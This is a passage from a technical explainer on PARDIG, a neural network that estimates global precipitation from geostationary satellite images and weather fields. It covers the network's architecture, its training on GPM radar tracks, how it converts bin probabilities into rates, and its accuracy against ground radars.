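| NOAA's GridSat-B1 | 3 | 0.07° | 3 hours | About 1980 |
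| NOAA's global mosaic | 4 | About 3 km | 1 hour | December 2020 |

Shalev and colleagues don't explain why PARDIG-NRT uses only 11 channels, but these are the 11 channels in the 2025 list to which Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11 contribute. The team may have wanted channels available all the way around the equator throughout the record.

The other six public channels probably have no data for most of the record along the equator between roughly 10°E and 45°E, which includes much of central and East Africa. The American and East Asian satellites cannot view this area, and no satellite in the European series carried these channels before Meteosat-12 entered service in late 2024. Google may have filled the gap from another source.

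#### Rebuilding PARDIG from public data

The public images for 2016 to 2025 are close to PARDIG-NRT's input. They include its 11 channels at the same 0.1° spacing and half-hourly rate. The 0.25° version is missing, but resampling the 0.1° images should give something similar. The match won't be exact, because a 0.25° cell covers 6.25 of the smaller cells and Google may have made its coarse version directly from finer images.

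PARDIG-NRT's training period ends in 2023, so anyone who also obtains the weather fields and the CORRA data could train a similar network on half-hourly public images. Running that network on data from 2026 onward is harder, because its input for each hour is eight frames, from 120 minutes before to 90 minutes after, and the public dataset has only four of them. The options are to estimate the missing frames from their neighbours, to build a half-hourly mosaic from the agencies' own data, or to train on hourly frames from the start.

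Shalev and colleagues don't test how much hourly frames would reduce accuracy. The reduction may be small, since PARDIG-LR receives images only every three hours and still performs nearly as well as PARDIG-NRT in their tests. But PARDIG-LR also receives microwave data and extra ERA5 fields, which may make up for the less frequent images.

*WeatherNext 3* describes the model's version of SatWeave as hourly at 0.1°, and the public dataset meets that specification in every year.

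#### GridSat-B1 and NOAA's current mosaic

GridSat-B1 is the better choice for long records because it starts more than three decades before SatWeave. It also has a slightly finer grid. PARDIG-LR starts in 1999 because its microwave data start then, although GridSat-B1 goes back further.

GridSat-B1 has far less information about any single day than SatWeave. It provides one visible (0.6 µm), one water vapour (6.7 µm) and one thermal infrared (11.0 µm) image every three hours, for a total of 24 single-channel images a day, compared with 816 in half-hourly SatWeave. A thunderstorm that lasts one hour has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a three-hourly frame, while half-hourly frames capture it about twice. GridSat-B1 also lacks a second thermal channel, so it cannot help distinguish thin ice cloud from a deep storm at night.

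NOAA's current mosaic has a finer grid than SatWeave, but NOAA provides only four bands, with a delay of two to three hours.

### Limits of a geostationary mosaic

#### High latitudes

At 60° latitude, even a satellite on the same meridian sits only about 22° above the horizon. A pixel that covers 2 km directly below the satellite stretches to about 6 km from north to south. At 70° it stretches to about 11 km, as large as a SatWeave cell.

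The slanted view also puts tall clouds in the wrong place. At 60°N, the top of a 12 km storm appears about 30 km too far north, or nearly three grid steps. Agrawal and colleagues do not mention a correction for this. A network that compares the images with correctly located precipitation could learn part of the shift, but it would also have to infer cloud height, because the shift depends on it.

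NOAA describes its own mosaic as ending at 60° latitude in one description, but gives 71° as the limit of valid data on another page. For the Arctic, it adds images from four polar-orbiting satellites, according to its *Other Imagery Resources*. SatWeave has only geostationary images, so it cannot have real observations beyond about 81°. That affects almost a tenth of the rows in its grid, but only about 1% of the Earth's surface.

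#### Overlapping views

Blending removes the visible seams, but it can distort clouds where two satellites view them from opposite sides. On the equator, halfway between the two GOES satellites, the top of a storm 12 km tall appears about 9 km too far west from GOES-East and 9 km too far east from GOES-West, so its two images are about 18 km apart. If the storm is narrower than that, an equal blend shows it twice, each time mixed with the warmer surroundings. A storm top at 215 K over sea at 293 K would appear as two patches at 254 K.

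Small timing differences add to the blur, because the satellites take several minutes to scan a disc and do not reach the same place at the same time. A storm moving at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes, which is almost one SatWeave cell.

#### Night

Eight of the 18 channels, including three of the 11 that PARDIG-NRT uses, depend entirely on sunlight and are dark at night. At any moment, about half the globe is therefore visible only in the infrared channels. The 3.83 µm channel still works at night, but it then records only heat, whereas by day it also records sunlight. NOAA's GeoColor images show true colour by day and infrared by night for the same reason.

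#### Changes of satellite

Agencies replace their satellites every few years, and a new instrument can have slightly different bands or calibration. A sudden change in SatWeave's brightness over one region may therefore come from a new satellite, so anyone studying cloud trends should check the replacement dates first.

The largest change affects the start of the record over the Americas. GOES-16, the first of NOAA's current generation of geostationary satellites, launched in November 2016 and took over the eastern position in December 2017. Its predecessor, GOES-13, had five channels, so it could supply at most five of the 11 that PARDIG-NRT uses. The western position had a five-channel satellite for about a year longer. SatWeave's other channels are therefore likely to be empty over most of the Americas for at least 2016.

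## How does PARDIG learn a global map from a narrow radar track?

SatWeave's images cover most of the globe every half hour but contain no precipitation rates, which the GPM Core Observatory supplies only along its track. Shalev and colleagues train a neural network on the places and times for which they have both. The network takes in satellite images and weather fields for the whole globe, and training brings its estimates along the track as close as possible to the GPM rates. The trained network can then estimate the rate at any other point from the same inputs.

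This only works if the inputs relate to precipitation in the same way off the track as on it. That is a reasonable assumption between about 67°N and 67°S, because the satellite's orbit determines where it measures, regardless of the weather below. Its measurements are therefore close to a random sample of the weather in that belt, over both land and sea. Gauges and ground radars sample it much less evenly.

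### The training answers

The correct answers come from CORRA, the GPM product also used to calibrate IMERG. Google's glossary describes the training data as "sparse spaceborne radar and radiometer observations", which is more exact than "radar data". The radiometer is the GPM Microwave Imager (GMI), a passive microwave sensor on the same satellite as the radar. PARDIG trains only on CORRA's estimate of the precipitation rate near the surface, so each answer consists of a latitude, longitude, time and rate.

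If each of the roughly 250,000 footprints that the satellite records in an hour is a circle 5 km across, together they cover

$$250{,}000 \times \pi \times (2.5\ \text{km})^2 \approx 4.9\ \text{million km}^2,$$

or about 1% of the Earth's surface. For the other 99%, there is no correct answer for that hour.

The radar measurements add up over the years, though. PARDIG-NRT's training period, 2016 to 2023, contains about 70,000 hours and therefore roughly 17.5 billion footprints. The radar scanned an average place within the satellite's range several hundred times, in different seasons and at different times of day.

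Shalev and colleagues train on each footprint at its exact position and time, without averaging footprints onto a grid. A value on a PARDIG map is therefore an estimate for a 5 km patch around the grid point. A footprint covers about 20 km², roughly a sixth of a 0.1° cell at the equator, so a small shower can have a much higher rate over such a patch than over the whole cell.

### What goes into one pass

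Each run of the network, or forward pass, centres on a full hour, *t*₀, and uses inputs from a four-hour window around it. When *t*₀ is 12:00, PARDIG-NRT takes in the state of the atmosphere at 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and eight SatWeave frames, one every half hour from 10:00 to 13:30.

The window can extend past noon because PARDIG estimates weather that has already happened. A later image can show whether a cloud that was growing at noon turned into a thunderstorm. This delays the estimate, since the network cannot run until the 13:30 frame has arrived.

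The atmospheric states come from HRES. ECMWF starts a new HRES forecast every six hours, so most of these states are forecasts for up to five hours ahead. They give temperature, humidity, wind, vertical air motion and geopotential (a measure of height) at 13 pressure levels, from near the ground to about 20 km up. At the surface, they give temperature, dew point, wind, pressure, cloud cover and incoming sunlight. The network also receives the time of day, the season and fixed maps of terrain, coastlines and lakes. It does not receive the precipitation that HRES calculates.

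The satellite images and the HRES data make up for each other's weaknesses. A cold cloud top in an image can belong to a thunderstorm or to a sheet of ice cloud. If the HRES data show moist air rising strongly through the lower atmosphere, a thunderstorm is more likely. HRES can put a storm in the wrong place, but the images show where the clouds actually are.

One pass takes in more than a billion values, about half of them from the images, but the two hours around *t*₀ contain only about 500,000 footprints to learn from.

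### From the grid to a mesh and back

Precipitation at one place depends partly on weather far away. A low-pressure system can be 2,000 km wide, and a network that used only data on the clouds overhead would miss it. But comparing each of the 6.5 million points on a 0.1° grid with every other point would take about 42 trillion comparisons. The network therefore condenses the data onto far fewer points, does most of its computation there and then returns to the fine grid.

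The coarse points form an *icosahedral mesh*. An icosahedron is a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, and repeating this until it has happened six times, produces

$$10 \times 4^6 + 2 = 40{,}962$$

corners, or nodes, spread over the sphere about 110 km apart. The spacing is nearly even, unlike that of a latitude–longitude grid.

The *encoder* is the part of the network that moves data from the grid to the mesh. It links each grid point to nearby nodes, converts the point's values into a learned summary and combines the summaries at each node into a list of 512 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, and they need not match any quantity a meteorologist would recognise. PARDIG-NRT has separate encoders for its 0.1° and 0.25° inputs, and both feed the same mesh. This kind of network, which passes information along links between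 points, is called a *graph neural network*.

The *processor* then combines information from different nodes in 16 layers of *attention*. In each layer, a node gathers information from the nodes around it as a weighted average. In its standard form, this is

$$u_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the information node *i* receives, and *v*ⱼ is the information from node *j*. The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is large when two other lists of numbers, *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, match well, and *d* is the length of those lists. The network calculates *q*ᵢ, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ from the nodes' current values, so the weights change with the weather. For example, a node just ahead of a cold front might receive information mainly from nodes behind the front. PARDIG calculates four such averages in parallel in every layer, with *d* = 128.

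Each average extends up to 32 steps across the mesh, or about 3,500 km. Information can travel halfway around the globe in six layers, and the network has 16. The network processes the whole sphere at once, so its maps have none of the seams that can appear when a network processes the globe tile by tile. Shalev and colleagues don't test how much this long range improves accuracy.

A mesh with 110 km spacing is too coarse to preserve the outline of a single storm. The *decoder*, which returns the data to a fine grid, therefore combines information from the three nodes at the corners of each grid point's mesh triangle with local detail that the encoder kept from the original inputs. This detail reaches the decoder through a *skip connection*. Four convolutional layers then refine the result. Each combines a point with its eight neighbours, so together they reach four cells in every direction,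 about 44 km at the equator.

The result is a *latent grid*, which for PARDIG-NRT has a point every 0.1°. Each point holds a list of numbers that describe the local weather during the window but are not yet precipitation rates.

### Asking for a rate at any place and time

The last part of the network, the *output head*, takes a latitude, a longitude and a time offset Δ*t* from *t*₀. In simplified notation, it calculates

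$$p = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Interp}(L, \text{lat}, \text{lon}),\; e(\Delta t)\big)$$

*L* is the latent grid, and Interp is a weighted average of the four grid points around the requested place. *e*(Δ*t*) is the time offset, represented as a list of numbers. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that turns these into *p*, the probabilities of different ranges of precipitation rate. A separate step converts the probabilities into a single rate.

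If a footprint lies 30% of the way from one grid column to the next and 40% of the way from one row to the next, the four surrounding grid points have weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The head uses these weights to average the descriptions of the weather at these points before it estimates precipitation, so its estimate for the footprint can be higher than its estimate for any of the four points.

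This head is what lets the researchers train on a track and map a globe. Both tasks use the same calculation with different coordinates.

| | Training | Making maps |
|---|---|---|
| Places | GPM footprints, at their exact positions | Every point on a global 0.1° grid |
| Times | Exact time of each footprint, up to 60 minutes before or after *t*₀ | 15 minutes before *t*₀, at *t*₀, and 15 and 30 minutes after |
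| Requests per pass | About 500,000 | About 26 million |
| Use of the output | Comparison with CORRA, then adjustment of the network | Four global maps |

All four maps come from one latent grid, and only Δ*t* differs between them. A storm moving at 60 km/h travels 45 km, or about four grid steps, between the first map and the last. The latent grid must therefore encode how the storm moves.

With one pass for every hour, the four times form a continuous 15-minute series. They are near the middle of the window because accuracy falls slightly towards its edges. An offset of 30 minutes before *t*₀ would have been about as accurate as one of 30 minutes after, but Shalev and colleagues chose the later one because it makes the newest estimates available sooner. Calculating all four maps takes about three seconds on one of Google's TPU v5p chips.

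They could also query the network every kilometre or every minute. Such maps would look finer but probably contain little extra information, because the inputs are at least 0.1° apart and the images come only every half hour.

The design comes from Google DeepMind's forecasting model WeatherNext 3, in which a similar head predicts temperature and dew point at weather stations. According to *WeatherNext 3*, that head also receives the elevation of the requested place and whether it is on land or at sea. PARDIG's head receives only the position and the time, though the network already takes terrain and coastlines as inputs. PARDIG is also smaller, with half as many attention layers and half as many numbers at each node.

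### Training on the track

The researchers trained PARDIG from scratch in 20,000 steps. Each step runs the network on a batch of 32 windows, which contain about 16 million footprints, and adjusts it to give the observed rates a higher probability. The adjustments start small, grow over the first 1,000 steps and then shrink gradually to zero.

Each adjustment also affects places that have no footprints, because the network applies the same calculations everywhere. For example, a correction based on a storm over the Pacific changes the estimates for similar clouds over the Congo. Radar measurements from 1% of the globe can therefore improve the estimates for the rest.

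Training ran for 20,000 steps of 32 windows each, or 640,000 windows. If there is one window for every hour from 2016 to 2023, the network trained on the whole period about nine times. Since each window covers two hours, it would have trained on most footprints about 18 times.

That much repetition makes some memorisation likely, and PARDIG-NRT does score higher on tracks it was trained on. At a threshold of 1 mm/h, its CSI is 0.51 against the 2023 GPM tracks, which were in its training data, and 0.47 against the unseen tracks of 2024 and 2025. At 15 mm/h, the CSI falls from 0.22 to 0.19, a larger relative drop.

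Most of PARDIG's skill therefore carries over to new tracks, and the scores from 2024 and 2025 better indicate its accuracy on the rest of the map. Scores against ground radar did not fall after 2023, and most of that radar data covers places and times without a GPM pass. If PARDIG had mainly memorised its training tracks, its scores away from them would have been poor all along.

### Why IMERG is not an input

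In preliminary experiments, Shalev and colleagues tried adding IMERG as an input, which already provides a precipitation rate for nearly every point on the globe. The network's scores against GPM improved, but its scores against independent data got worse. The researchers don't publish these scores.

They explain that IMERG is most accurate where PARDIG has training answers. Every CORRA footprint coincides with a GMI reading, and IMERG also uses GMI, with microwave rates calibrated to CORRA. During training, the network would therefore always receive IMERG at its most accurate, when it is close to a copy of the answer. Elsewhere, GMI readings are usually unavailable, so NASA relies on other microwave sensors, morphed rates and infrared images.

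A simplified example shows how this can make estimates worse. Suppose IMERG's typical error is 1 mm/h under the GPM satellite and 4 mm/h elsewhere, while an estimate from images and weather fields has a typical error of 2 mm/h everywhere. If the errors are independent, the best mix under the satellite gives IMERG 80% of the weight, which reduces the error from 2 to 0.9 mm/h. With the same weights elsewhere, the error rises from 2 to 3.2 mm/h. IMERG should get only 20% of the weight there, but the network has no training examples from which to learn that.

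The explanation accounts for both the better and the worse scores and is probably right, but without published numbers it's hard to tell how large the effect was. A version of IMERG built without GMI might avoid the problem, but Shalev and colleagues do not report trying one.

Raw microwave readings from other satellites, which PARDIG-LR uses, are safer. The times when those satellites pass over a place have little to do with where GPM is, so the training data include footprints both with and without a fresh reading, and the network can learn how much to rely on it.

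### Why training excludes ground data

PARDIG doesn't use measurements from ground radars or rain gauges as inputs, as training targets or to correct its output afterward. One reason Shalev and colleagues give is that a model trained on ground data has to extrapolate to oceans and climates where there is none. Such a model can also pick up differences in calibration between national measurement networks.

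SatRain's US-trained networks are biased in other countries, which supports this concern. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues report strong biases in their station-trained predictions for places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas.

But this is an argument against using ground data alone. A network could learn from GPM everywhere and also from ground instruments where they exist. The WeatherNext 3 team did something similar to reduce its model's biases, adding 2,000 random locations with values from ECMWF's models to every hour of training data. The biases shrank greatly, and predictions for stations outside the training data got no worse. Nobody has published a comparable test for PARDIG, so it is unclear whether a mixture would beat GPM alone. A mixture might help most with drizzle and light snow, which the GPM radar detects poorly.

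The stronger reason is that ground data are a fair test of the maps only if they weren't used to make them. The team needed that test in the IMERG experiment, where scores against GPM alone would have led it to keep an input that made the maps worse.

The separation is not quite complete, because a little ground information can reach PARDIG through its ECMWF weather fields. ECMWF's models take in pressure and humidity readings from surface stations and, over the United States, some rain estimates from radars and gauges. The effect on the tests is probably small, because these observations do little to correct the models' rainfall, and PARDIG-NRT doesn't receive that rainfall.

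### Why there are two versions

Shalev and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on different inputs, because no single set of inputs offers detail, a record of several decades and a short delay. SatWeave and the hourly HRES fields begin in 2016. ERA5 goes back much further, but even its preliminary data take about five days to appear.

| | PARDIG-NRT | PARDIG-LR |
|---|---|---|
| Weather fields | HRES: 0.25° aloft, 0.1° and 0.25° at the surface | ERA5: 0.25° throughout |
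| Extra weather fields | None | Total water vapour, energy available to thunderstorms, surface pressure, sea surface temperature, precipitation |
| Geostationary images | SatWeave: 11 channels, every 30 minutes | GridSat-B1: 3 channels, every 3 hours |
| Microwave data | None | Hourly mosaic: 17 channels, 0.25° |
| Latent grid | 0.1° | 0.25° |
| GPM training data | 2016 to 2023 | March 2014 to 2023 |
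| Maps | 2016 to the present | 1999 to 2023 |

PARDIG-LR has far fewer input images. If its input window is also four hours long, two thirds of its passes include only one GridSat-B1 frame, which shows where the clouds are but not how they are moving. Microwave data from instruments on American and European polar-orbiting satellites help fill this gap. These instruments also respond to temperature and moisture.

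One of the extra fields is ERA5's own precipitation. ERA5 calculates precipitation with the same model everywhere, so its estimates should be about as good off the GPM satellite's track as on it. IMERG is left out because its quality depends on where that satellite is.

PARDIG-NRT doesn't use microwave data because a live feed would need more infrastructure work. *WeatherNext 3* describes an earlier version of PARDIG that combined microwave data with geostationary images and fields from ERA5 or HRES. Adding microwave data to PARDIG-NRT could well improve it, but comparing the two released versions can't show by how much, because so many of their other inputs differ.

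PARDIG-LR reaches its 0.1° spacing by querying a 0.25° latent grid between its grid points, which is another reason its maps contain less fine detail.

PARDIG-LR also has to extrapolate in time. The GPM satellite launched in February 2014, so the first 15 years of the record have no CORRA estimates to train on, and the network has to apply what it learned from later years to data from older sensors.

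PARDIG-NRT has a milder form of the same problem at the other end of its record. ERA5 uses one fixed version of ECMWF's model, but HRES changes whenever ECMWF upgrades it, most recently on 12 May 2026. The WeatherNext 3 team included data from the new version when training its operational forecasting model. PARDIG-NRT's training data end in December 2023 and its published accuracy tests end in 2025, so neither covers the upgraded HRES that now supplies its weather fields.

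## How are predicted probabilities turned into precipitation rates?

For each place and time, PARDIG's neural network outputs 14 probabilities, one for each range of precipitation rates. A calculation then converts these into the single rate shown on the public maps. This step does not use a neural network, so Google DeepMind could change it without retraining PARDIG.

### The trouble with averages

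It would be simpler to have the network output a rate and to train it to minimise the squared error, which is the square of the difference between its estimate and the GPM measurement. But the inputs never determine the rate completely. Suppose the satellite images and weather fields are the same on ten occasions, and GPM measured no rain on seven of them, 2 mm/h on two and 20 mm/h on one. The network has to give the same estimate *x* all ten times, and its average squared error is

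$$\frac{7x^2 + 2(x-2)^2 + (x-20)^2}{10} = (x - 2.4)^2 + 35.04$$

The error is smallest at *x* = 2.4 mm/h, the average of the ten measurements. The total amount of rain is then correct, but the map shows rain on seven dry occasions and never shows the downpour. A network trained this way produces too much light rain and too little heavy rain. ERA5 has a similar bias, but for other reasons.

Shalev and colleagues say that training on the absolute error causes the same fault. Strictly speaking, the absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 0 mm/h in this example. Predicting the median avoids the false drizzle but misses all the rain.

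Averaging is a bigger problem in forecasts, because the range of possible outcomes widens with every hour. PARDIG estimates weather that satellites have already imaged, so it has less uncertainty to average over. Some uncertainty remains because similar cloud tops can produce very different amounts of rain.

### Fourteen bins

PARDIG's alternative comes from *MetNet* (Sønderby, Espeholt and colleagues, 2020), which presents a Google model that forecasts US precipitation up to eight hours ahead. The model is trained to give a probability for each of 512 precipitation-rate bins, each 0.2 mm/h wide. The resulting distribution can take any shape, such as a high chance of no rain with a small chance of a downpour.

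PARDIG has 14 bins of unequal width, with these boundaries in mm/h:

0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.6, 2.4, 4, 7, 15, 25, 35, 50, 75, 100

Rates below 0.01 mm/h count as dry, and the last bin also includes everything above 100 mm/h. Unequal bins give more detail where most of the data are. Rates above 25 mm/h are very rare, but about three quarters of MetNet's bins cover them, compared with only four of PARDIG's. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), which includes a network of the same type, used 32 bins and put everything above 50 mm/h in the last one.

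The network first calculates a score *z* for each bin. The *softmax* function turns the 14 scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{13} e^{z_j}}$$

Shalev and colleagues limit the scores to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable. As a result, no bin can be more than *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as another.

Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which for one footprint is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network predicted for the bin containing the GPM measurement. The cross-entropy is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Over the ten occasions above, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts probabilities of 0.7 for dry, 0.2 for the bin containing 2 mm/h and 0.1 for the bin containing 20 mm/h, so the output still includes the chance of a downpour.

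Cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins. If GPM measured 5 mm/h, the loss is the same whether the model wrongly assigns a given probability to the next bin up or to the dry bin. This probably matters little with billions of footprints, because the loss is still lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. The 2021 nowcasting paper gave heavier rain more weight in its loss, which helped in its tests, but PARDIG's loss has no such weighting.

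### From probabilities to a rate

The *exceedance probability* at a boundary is the predicted probability that precipitation is at or above that rate. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the bins from there up:

$$E_k = P(\text{rate} \ge b_k) = \sum_{j=k}^{13} p_j$$

Here *b*ₖ is one of the 13 boundaries from 0.01 to 75 mm/h. The exceedance probability never increases as the boundary rises.

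Shalev and colleagues use a threshold, *τ*ₖ, below 0.5 for the exceedance probability at every boundary. Taking the highest rate with an exceedance probability of at least 0.5 would give the median, but even in a storm, the network rarely gives heavy rain a probability of at least 50% at one particular point. A map of medians therefore has too little rain, and the rain it does have is too weak.

| Boundary (mm/h) | Threshold, PARDIG-NRT | Threshold, PARDIG-LR |
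|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 25, 35, 50, 75 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The rule is to find the highest boundary whose exceedance probability reaches its threshold. If there is none, the rate is 0. Otherwise the rate lies between this boundary, *b*ₖ, and the next one:

$$r = b_k + \frac{s}{s + d}\,(b_{k+1} - b_k)$$

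Here *s* is how far the exceedance probability is above the threshold at the lower boundary, and *d* is how far it is below the threshold at the upper boundary. The rate is close to *b*ₖ when the probability only just reaches the threshold at the lower boundary, and close to *b*ₖ₊₁ when it nearly reaches the threshold at the upper boundary.

#### A worked example

Suppose PARDIG-NRT gives the following exceedance probabilities for one point, with negligible values above 15 mm/h.

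| Boundary (mm/h) | Exceedance probability | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.30 | No |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.22 | No |

The highest boundary reached is 4 mm/h, with 0.04 to spare. The next, 7 mm/h, falls short by 0.09. The rate is therefore

$$r = 4 + \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.09} \times (7 - 4) \approx 4.9\ \text{mm/h}$$

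If the threshold were 0.5 at every boundary, the highest boundary reached would be 1.6 mm/h. Its probability would exceed the threshold by 0.02, while the probability for 2.4 mm/h would fall short by 0.05. Interpolating between the two would give 1.6 + (0.02/0.07) × 0.8, or about 1.8 mm/h. Depending on the thresholds, the same network prediction can therefore appear on the map as light rain or as rain nearly three times as heavy.

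If we take the middle of each higher bin as its typical rate, the mean of this distribution is between about 4.3 and 5.1 mm/h, depending on how much of the probability below 1.6 mm/h is for no rain. The mean and PARDIG's rule nearly agree here, but they differ on the ten occasions described earlier. The exceedance probability on those occasions is 0.3 up to 1.6 mm/h and 0.1 from 2.4 to 15 mm/h, so it reaches none of the thresholds. PARDIG's rule therefore gives 0 mm/h every time, while the mean is 2.4 mm/h.

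#### Sudden jumps

The probability thresholds are lower at high rates, so a point can reach a high boundary without reaching any of the lower ones. Suppose the network predicts a 75% chance of no rain and a 17% chance of at least 25 mm/h. The chance of at least 0.01 mm/h is then 25%, which is below the 32% threshold for that boundary, but the 17% chance of at least 25 mm/h is above its 16% threshold. The rule takes the highest boundary reached, so the map shows more than 25 mm/h. If the chance of at least 25 mm/h were 15% and the point reached no other boundary, the map would show 0.

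Shalev and colleagues say such reversals happen only occasionally, which makes sense because a distribution should rarely have so little probability between dry and torrential. This could happen at the edge of an intense storm whose exact position is uncertain. An isolated cell of very heavy rain with dry neighbours may therefore be a product of the conversion.

### How the thresholds were fitted

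Lowering the threshold at a boundary puts more points at or above that boundary, so the thresholds control how often each rate appears on the maps. Shalev and colleagues chose them so that rates between 1 and 25 mm/h appear about as often as in the GPM measurements. For example, if GPM measured at least 7 mm/h in 0.5% of its footprints, the right threshold is the one at which 0.5% of PARDIG's estimates are at least 7 mm/h. They also wanted PARDIG-NRT and PARDIG-LR to have similar distributions. All the published thresholds are even hundredths, so the fit is approximate.

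PARDIG-LR's thresholds are lower at every boundary. Its coarser inputs probably make heavy rain harder to locate, so the network predicts high exceedance probabilities less often, and a lower threshold is needed to produce the same amount of heavy rain.

Earlier MetNet models also used thresholds that varied with the rate, but to give yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the rate would reach 4 mm/h. Their developers chose the thresholds that scored best on held-out data. Sønderby and colleagues used the F1 score, which ranks thresholds in the same order as the CSI. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021), which presents MetNet-2, describes setting one threshold per rate on held-out data. For MetNet-3, Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues optimised the thresholds for the CSI in *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations*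 (2023).

The two aims lead to different maps. Suppose a map has a CSI of *C* at some rate, and one more point, with exceedance probability *q*, is marked as reaching that rate. On average this adds *q* hits and 1 − *q* false alarms. Each new hit was a miss before, so only the false alarms enlarge the CSI's denominator, and the extra point raises the score only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

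PARDIG-NRT's CSI against GPM tracks it was not trained on is 0.47 at 1 mm/h, which puts the break-even point at about 0.32, the same as PARDIG's actual threshold. At 15 mm/h the CSI is 0.19 and the break-even point is about 0.16, below the threshold of 0.22. If the network's probabilities are accurate, thresholds tuned for the CSI would therefore have put more heavy rain on the maps than GPM measures. PARDIG's thresholds probably give a slightly lower CSI at high rates but a realistic amount of heavy rain.

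Matching frequencies doesn't ensure that the rain is in the right place. It also makes PARDIG's frequencies depend on GPM's, so a check against other instruments is useful. Over the United States and Japan, PARDIG's hourly totals reach a given amount, up to 25 mm, about 0.8 to 1.3 times as often as totals from ground radar. Over Europe, this holds only up to 7 mm, and larger amounts appear too rarely in PARDIG.

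### What this means for the published rates

Shalev and colleagues mention the mean and a fixed percentile as alternatives to PARDIG's rule and leave the comparison to future work. If the probabilities are accurate, the mean should be better for estimating the total water that falls on a river basin over a season, because its errors cancel out. PARDIG's rule should be better for counting hours of heavy rain. Users can't calculate these alternatives from the public maps, which contain the rates but not the 14 probabilities.

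Outside the range from 1 to 25 mm/h, the thresholds are rough approximations. Below 1 mm/h, Shalev and colleagues use the threshold for 1 mm/h, because GPM misses some drizzle and matching its frequencies would copy the error. This only partly fixes the problem, because the network learned its probabilities from the same measurements. Above 25 mm/h, they use the threshold for 25 mm/h, because such rates are too rare to match reliably.

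The highest rate on the maps is 75 mm/h, and the lowest above zero is 0.01 mm/h. The rule has no boundary above 75 mm/h to interpolate towards, so any point that reaches the threshold there gets exactly that value. A value of 75 therefore means "75 or more". Shalev and colleagues note that estimates for single points have little skill at such high rates anyway.

### Hourly totals

Shalev and colleagues label each hourly total by the end of its hour, so the total for 13:00 is the average of the maps for 12:15, 12:30, 12:45 and 13:00. The first two maps come from the network's run centred on 12:00 and the last two from the run centred on 13:00.

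Suppose a storm is growing over one point, and the maps show these rates:

| Time | 12:00 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 12:45 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (mm/h) | 0 | 1 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 12 |

The total for 13:00 is (1 + 4.9 + 8.1 + 12)/4 = 6.5 mm. *WeatherNext 3* describes this step as summing the 15-minute rates, which gives the same total only if each rate is first converted to the depth that falls in 15 minutes. Summing the unconverted rates would give 26 mm, four times too much.

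Combining datasets requires care with the hour labels, because some datasets label an hour by its start, as Shalev and colleagues themselves do in their maps of individual storms. A one-hour mismatch is serious because the correlation between PARDIG-NRT maps an hour apart is only 0.38 over the United States.

Because the equal-weighted average treats each rate as if it had lasted for the previous 15 minutes, it overestimates the total while a storm is growing and underestimates it while the storm fades. Shalev and colleagues later found that *trapezoidal* weights can give modestly better hourly scores. These include the map from the start of the hour and give the first and last maps half the weight of the others:

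$$R_{1h} = \tfrac{1}{8}\,(0 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 4.9 + 2 \times 8.1 + 12) = 5.0\ \text{mm}$$

Anyone working from the 15-minute maps can use these weights instead. The choice makes little difference to daily totals, because the hourly differences cancel except at the start and end of the day. The two daily totals differ by an eighth of the change in rate between the first map and the last, or 1.5 mm if the rate rose from 0 to 12 mm/h.

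## How accurate is PARDIG against ground radars and rain gauges?

Because PARDIG's network is not trained on data from ground radars or rain gauges, Shalev and colleagues could test it against both. They compared hourly totals from PARDIG-NRT, PARDIG-LR and five other products with measurements from radar networks on three continents and from more than 36,000 gauges. No other product had a higher average score than PARDIG-NRT in any of these hourly tests. Its relative lead was greatest in heavy rain, although it still misses most of the heaviest rain.

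### The Critical Success Index

The main score in these tests is the Critical Success Index (CSI), the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. For each place and hour, there is a hit if both the map and the radar reach a chosen threshold, such as 4 mm in an hour. There is a miss if only the radar reaches it, and a false alarm if only the map does.

A perfect map scores 1, and a map with no hits scores 0. Cases in which both the map and the ground measurement stay below the threshold don't count. Most places are dry most of the time, so if these cases counted, a map without any rain would look very accurate.

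The table shows the outcome for every 100 times that US radar data reach 4 mm in an hour. MSWEP-GC is the gauge-corrected version of MSWEP.

| Map | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 57 | 43 | 53 | 0.37 |
| MSWEP-GC | 47 | 53 | 60 | 0.29 |
| IMERG Final | 44 | 56 | 69 | 0.26 |
| ERA5 | 14 | 86 | 40 | 0.10 |

These counts follow from two shares that Shalev and colleagues publish. *Recall* is the share of observed events that the map reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the map's events that occurred. PARDIG-NRT's recall is 0.57, so it reproduces 57 of every 100 observed events. Its precision is 0.52, so the map has 57/0.52 ≈ 110 events, of which 53 are false alarms.

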